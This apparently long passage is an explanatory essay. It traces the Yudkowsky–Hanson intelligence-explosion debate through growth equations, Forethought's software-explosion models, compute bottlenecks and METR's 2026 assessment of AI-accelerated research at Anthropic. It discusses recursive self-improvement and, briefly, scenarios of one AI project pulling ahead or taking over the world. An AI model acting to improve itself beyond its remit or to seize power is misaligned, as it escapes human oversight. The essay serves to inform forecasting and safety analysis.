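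A similar objection is that AI researchers need computers for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats research effort as a combination of labour and computing power. If neither is a good substitute for the other, adding AI researchers without adding computers raises research effort only up to a ceiling. An explosion would then require past discoveries to make new ones so much easier that human researchers alone could set it off, which the paper treats as fairly implausible. This is a more serious problem for Yudkowsky's wider argument than for the upload model, in which the researchers produce faster chips.

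### Flatline or explode

The growth laws that Yudkowsky's own recipe produces don't support his claim that a self-improving AI should stall or explode, with only a narrow keyhole in between. In the law dy/dt = y^p, p measures how strongly the stock y affects growth. When 0 ≤ p < 1, y grows in the long run as t^(1/(1−p)), so it never levels off and never explodes. This holds across a whole range of diminishing returns, including the square-root law (p = 1/2), which gives quadratic growth.

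*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches the same division in an economic model of AI research. The growth rate keeps rising when returns are above 1. When returns are below 1, it falls, although the technology keeps improving. The rate settles at a constant, which gives steady exponential growth, only when returns are exactly 1.

We can also infer little about the curve's early course from its shape. Three curves that start at y = 1, with p equal to 0.9, 1 and 1.1, grow a thousandfold in about 10, 7 and 5 units of time, respectively. When the third curve reaches infinity, at t = 10, the first has grown by a factor of 1,024. People would call all three an explosion if a unit of time were a day, but they would have time to adapt to the first thousandfold rise in any of them if it were a decade.

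Yudkowsky restated the claim in a comment as a prediction that AI would miss "the human timescale keyhole", which concerns the speed of growth rather than the shape of the curve. On 9 December he supported it with arithmetic. A two-gigahertz processor performs 10^15 operations in about six days and 10^19 in about 160 years. He argued that an AI that explodes at all will probably need fewer steps than the first number or more than the second, because the gap between them is fairly narrow. He called this version "pretty naive", and it is weak, because the gap is narrow only if one treats a vast range of powers of ten as equally likely. People will build the first such AIs on human budgets and schedules, so there is a reason for human timescales to matter.

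Yudkowsky's argument from history was better. He argued that evolution had met no obvious slowdown on the way to human brains. He mocked the idea that intelligent designers would use up the easy improvements and then meet difficulties in exactly the right places to produce a smooth rise. He also asked why the easy improvements should run out near the human level and not far above it. Hanson replied that the fourfold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains was far from enough to show that natural selection had not met diminishing returns.

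The objections don't defeat Yudkowsky's point about sudden jumps, since a smooth equation can't describe an AI that suddenly acquires ten thousand times as many computers. But his choice between stalling and exploding left out other possibilities. He himself allowed that programmers might push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, though he thought this less likely.

### One project or a whole economy

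Hanson's "real sticking point" was still whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest. He distinguished an AI system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that developers can add or exchange. If AIs improve mostly by gaining content, and developers share standards and content, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any project leaving the others behind. To pull far ahead, a lone project would need a series of deep insights into architecture. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, but he thought that was nowhere near enough to take over the world, and he had seen no sign of even that many insights in AI research.

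In February 2010 he made the same point with a parody called "Is the City-ularity Near?". The land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how people had organised the city, and nobody fully understands why that organisation works. He imagined a group that discovers a deep theory of cities, builds a perfect one, earns trillions from it and conquers the world. Nobody worries about this, he wrote, because good cities come from getting many details right. He thought minds were similar, with so many parts depending on each other that nobody could know enough to redesign one from scratch.

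On 3 December, Yudkowsky had explained why he expected a local rise. AIs with different designs would store what they learned in different forms, so an AI could change its own code more easily than it could sell the change to another AI. He pointed out that AI programmers in 2008 could buy data but not ready-made knowledge to plug into a new system. Hanson replied three days later that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms and then settle on shared standards. He expected groups that share improvements to beat loners who start from scratch.

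The city analogy describes how people improve things they only partly understand. It applies less well to an AI that can test thousands of changes on a copy of itself, which no city planner can do. That AI would still need to find enough good changes, and neither man had evidence about how many there were. The upload model can't help here, because Yudkowsky put the whole economy on the same chips, so the engineers speed up together with their customers and competitors. In reply to "Wrapping Up", he pointed out that even if no AI raced ahead of the other AIs, all of them together might still race ahead of humans.

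## What became of the argument in later debates and measurements?

### From recursion to returns

Five years after the post, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as a question about returns, asking how much extra thinking a mind gains by applying its thinking to faster computers, larger brains or better mind designs.

Yudkowsky described the possible outcomes with k, a number he borrowed from Fermi's reactor. If k is well below 1, the result is a "fizzle". Many problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step of progress, so an AI that reinvested its gains would soon gain almost nothing. In this scenario Moore's Law also ends, partly because faster chips achieve too little to pay for new factories. If k is close to 1, AI gradually speeds up an economy that keeps growing exponentially, a view he attributed roughly to Hanson. If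 k is far above 1, the result is an explosion.

He also added a detail that his 2008 posts had left out: about 0.6 percent of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died down. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. The length of each round therefore matters as much as the return on it. In the upload model, a round includes making new chips. In the 2013 explosion scenario, the AI rewrites its own software or gets hold of existing computers, so it doesn't have to wait for a factory.

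Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its return curve and say which historical observations would refute it. He posed this as an open problem and did not supply the numbers.

By 2021, deep learning was producing capable systems that did not rewrite themselves. In published conversations with Yudkowsky that year, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said that the early writings had relied too much on self-improvement as an abstraction. Paul Christiano, also an AI researcher, expected substantial progress in AI before any self-improving takeoff. Yudkowsky later said that deep learning had advanced faster and earlier than in the picture he had argued for with Hanson. The warning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, does not depend on an AI improving itself. Hanson wrote in 2023 that he still found a sudden local takeoff unlikely, because one system would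 have to find a way to improve itself that was far better than everyone else's.

### A threshold for the loop

The research organisation Forethought came closest to supplying the missing curve, in two papers from 2025. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagined AIs that can do all the work of AI researchers, with the number of computer chips held fixed. Better AI then amounts to more research labour, which produces better software and so even better AI. "Software" here covers algorithms, training data, training methods and the tools built around a model.

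Whether this loop speeds up depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. As in the upload model, the dividing line is an r of 1, where each doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research as the last. If r is 2, each doubling needs only 1.4 times as much research as the last and takes about 30 percent less time, provided that twice as many researchers get twice as much done.

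The word "strong" left this vague in 2008, because r also counts the rising difficulty of research, which the push test leaves out. Moore's Law scores very high on this measure, with an r of about 5 for chip density on the growth rates that Bloom and colleagues used. This is why the uploads' speed goes to infinity so easily.

The second paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), puts the loop into equations. Leaving out some constants, they are

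dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β), where R = L^α × C^(1−α)

S is the level of software, R is research effort, L is labour and C is computing power for experiments. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β for improvements getting harder to find. Since AIs do the research, L is proportional to S, while C stays fixed. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λα−β), so it rises only if the ratio r = λα/β is greater than 1.

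The paper's middle values of α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25 give r = 1.2 and make dS/dt proportional to S^1.05. This is one of the growth laws that Moravec studied, with a power only just above 1.

### Where the estimate comes from

| Step in the estimate | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Measured gains in computer vision, compared with growth in the number of researchers | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AIs more capable, as well as cheaper to train | 2.8 |
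| Improvements made after the main training also count | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't pick easy improvements at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The first row is estimated directly from the field's record, and the rest are adjustments based on looser evidence. For the second row, small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so the paper uses 2. The other steps scale in proportion, so without this doubling r would be 0.6 and progress would slow down. The paper allows for values of r from 0.4 to 3.6 and gives about a 60 percent chance that progress will accelerate at first.

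The next table shows how much depends on r. It uses the paper's middle values for everything else and ignores any limit on how good software can get. Software had recently been doubling about every three months. Full automation speeds this up eightfold, so the first doubling takes about 11 days.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Result if software had no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | Growth keeps slowing but never stops |
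| 1 | The same length | Exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | Infinite after about 11 months |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | Infinite after about 2.7 months |

The eightfold figure is itself a guess, from a range of 2 to 32. The paper defines full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. By the equations above, having 30 times as many researchers would make software progress about 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast would multiply that by another 5.5, for a total speed-up of about 15 times. Five AI researchers surveyed gave answers that imply a speed-up of 10 or 28 times, depending on how the question was asked. The paper uses 8 as its middle value, lower than all of these, partly because weaker AIs would already have made the easy improvements.

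Software can't improve forever. The paper supposes that training the first fully automated researchers takes 10^28 operations, compared with roughly 10^24 for everything a human learns in a lifetime. AI training could therefore become about ten thousand times more efficient before it matched human learning. It could then surpass human learning, since a brain sees very little data for its size and evolution was limited to slow cells. With a wide margin for error, the paper puts the limit on software 6 to 16 factors of ten away, equal to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. In the simulations, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches this limit.

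The simulations give about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of ordinary AI progress will happen in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of it will. The chances of the same amounts of progress in four months are about 40 and 10 percent, respectively.

The feedback adds surprisingly little in the middle case. If r starts at 1.2 and falls to zero at the limit, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. With the paper's middle values, this takes just under five months, and the pace peaks about a third above where it began. The first year brings about 4.4 years' worth of ordinary progress, compared with four if the pace had stayed where automation put it. The baseline is four because software accounts for half of recent progress, so an eightfold speed-up in software is a fourfold speed-up overall. The loop mostly keeps progress from slowing down, and most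 of the speed-up comes from the initial jump. Explosive runs need a higher r and a distant limit.

### Whether experiments break the loop

The equations assume that enough labour can make up for any shortage of computers. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 1 in this model. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, an elasticity of 0.8 puts the ceiling at 16 times the starting level, and an elasticity of 0.5 puts it at twice that level. Software would still improve after research effort hit the ceiling, but with the paper's value for β, it would grow as the fourth power of time, which is slower than any exponential.

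The paper cites strong dissent from Erdil and Barnett, who doubted in 2025 that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms. Eth and Davidson answered the general worry by arguing that better algorithms have also reduced the computation needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of chips could support more and more of them. This reply works for experiments on models of a fixed ability, but it works less well if the experiments that matter most are nearly as large as the training run for the best current model.

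Some algorithms may improve efficiency only at larger scales. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that a handful of such algorithms may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. If so, part of what looks like software progress came from buying more chips, and would stop if the number of chips stopped growing. Epoch AI also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten. An error of that size would make an estimate of 1.2 for r unreliable.

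The best evidence against a tight computing bottleneck comes from interviews reported in *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of an AI takeoff. AI researchers said that with a tenth of the computing power they would work only 40 percent more slowly. But full automation, as Forethought defines it, would multiply labour by 900 with no extra chips. Nobody has run a laboratory with anything like that ratio of labour to chips, so the interviews can't settle how much extra labour alone could speed up research.

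### A model that speeds up its own training

Google DeepMind produced a small closed loop in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to computer programs and automatic tests select the best ones. AlphaEvolve made one part of the code for training Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. It also simplified a circuit for one of Google's AI chips.

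The system therefore improved the process that makes its own successor, as a seed AI would. But the gain is much like that from an optimising compiler. If 1 percent faster training led to 1 percent more improvement in the next round, and so on, the total would be 1.01 percent. This total leaves out any increase in the successor's ability to find improvements, which would matter much more and which training time doesn't measure.

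### The push test at Anthropic

A larger version of the push test is to add better AI models to a whole laboratory's research staff and see whether the research speeds up. The fullest attempt to find out is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

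METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure falls to 1.4 if models from all developers are included. METR guessed that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

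Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

It also isn't a clean push test, because other things changed along with the models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, pointed out that a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. This research compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as an explanation. He used a formula in which software progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45, and found that AI's share of the speed-up drops below half. If he is right, some of the feedback runs through the company's budget. That loop could still be strong, but Forethought's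 models don't describe it because they hold computing power fixed.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew a much more dramatic conclusion from METR's estimate, putting the current boost to labour at around tenfold. Training compute also contributes to progress, so doubling the overall pace through software alone requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Her estimate is higher still because faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a boost of about twelvefold. Such reports deserve caution, and Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, had already asked how the company worded an earlier staff survey and how long people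 spent answering it.

Cotra's argument also helps distinguish a one-time speed-up from a sustained one. Because human hiring continues at roughly its old rate and each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the pace at double. A single boost to labour would raise the pace only temporarily. A lasting doubled pace would therefore be evidence of a sustained loop, though only a pace that keeps rising would show that the loop is strong enough to accelerate.

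### One jump or a rising pace?

On public models alone, progress looks like a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos, with no other change in the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, granted that this reading was possible but argued that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out, because they continue the faster trend. However, those models cover only a short period, and a trend with twice the earlier slope does not yet show that growth keeps getting faster.

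AI progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In an analysis of several measures, it found that these models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. A new training method can therefore produce a change as large as the one METR measured. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

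Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from the private version of that report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

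Anthropic said on 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The threshold concerns how fast progress is, not whether it will keep getting faster.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than growth in compute to the recent rise in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A software loop could therefore speed up most of this kind of progress, but people can also find better algorithms, and Kaplan doesn't separate their work from AI's. He also called compute "perhaps the most important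 resource" for AI research, which supports those who expect a compute bottleneck.

Forecasters interpreted METR's result differently. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 below 4 percent. They now expect AIs to surpass the best human research teams in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

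Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examined each link in the loop separately. He concluded that better models add much more research labour than he had thought, and that extra research effort improves the models somewhat more than he had thought. He changed his mind least about the link between these two, which is how much useful research the extra labour produces when compute is limited. METR's result counts against the view that extra labour hardly helps unless compute grows faster too. But it doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that limited compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He wrote that whether progress would keep accelerating "could still go either way".
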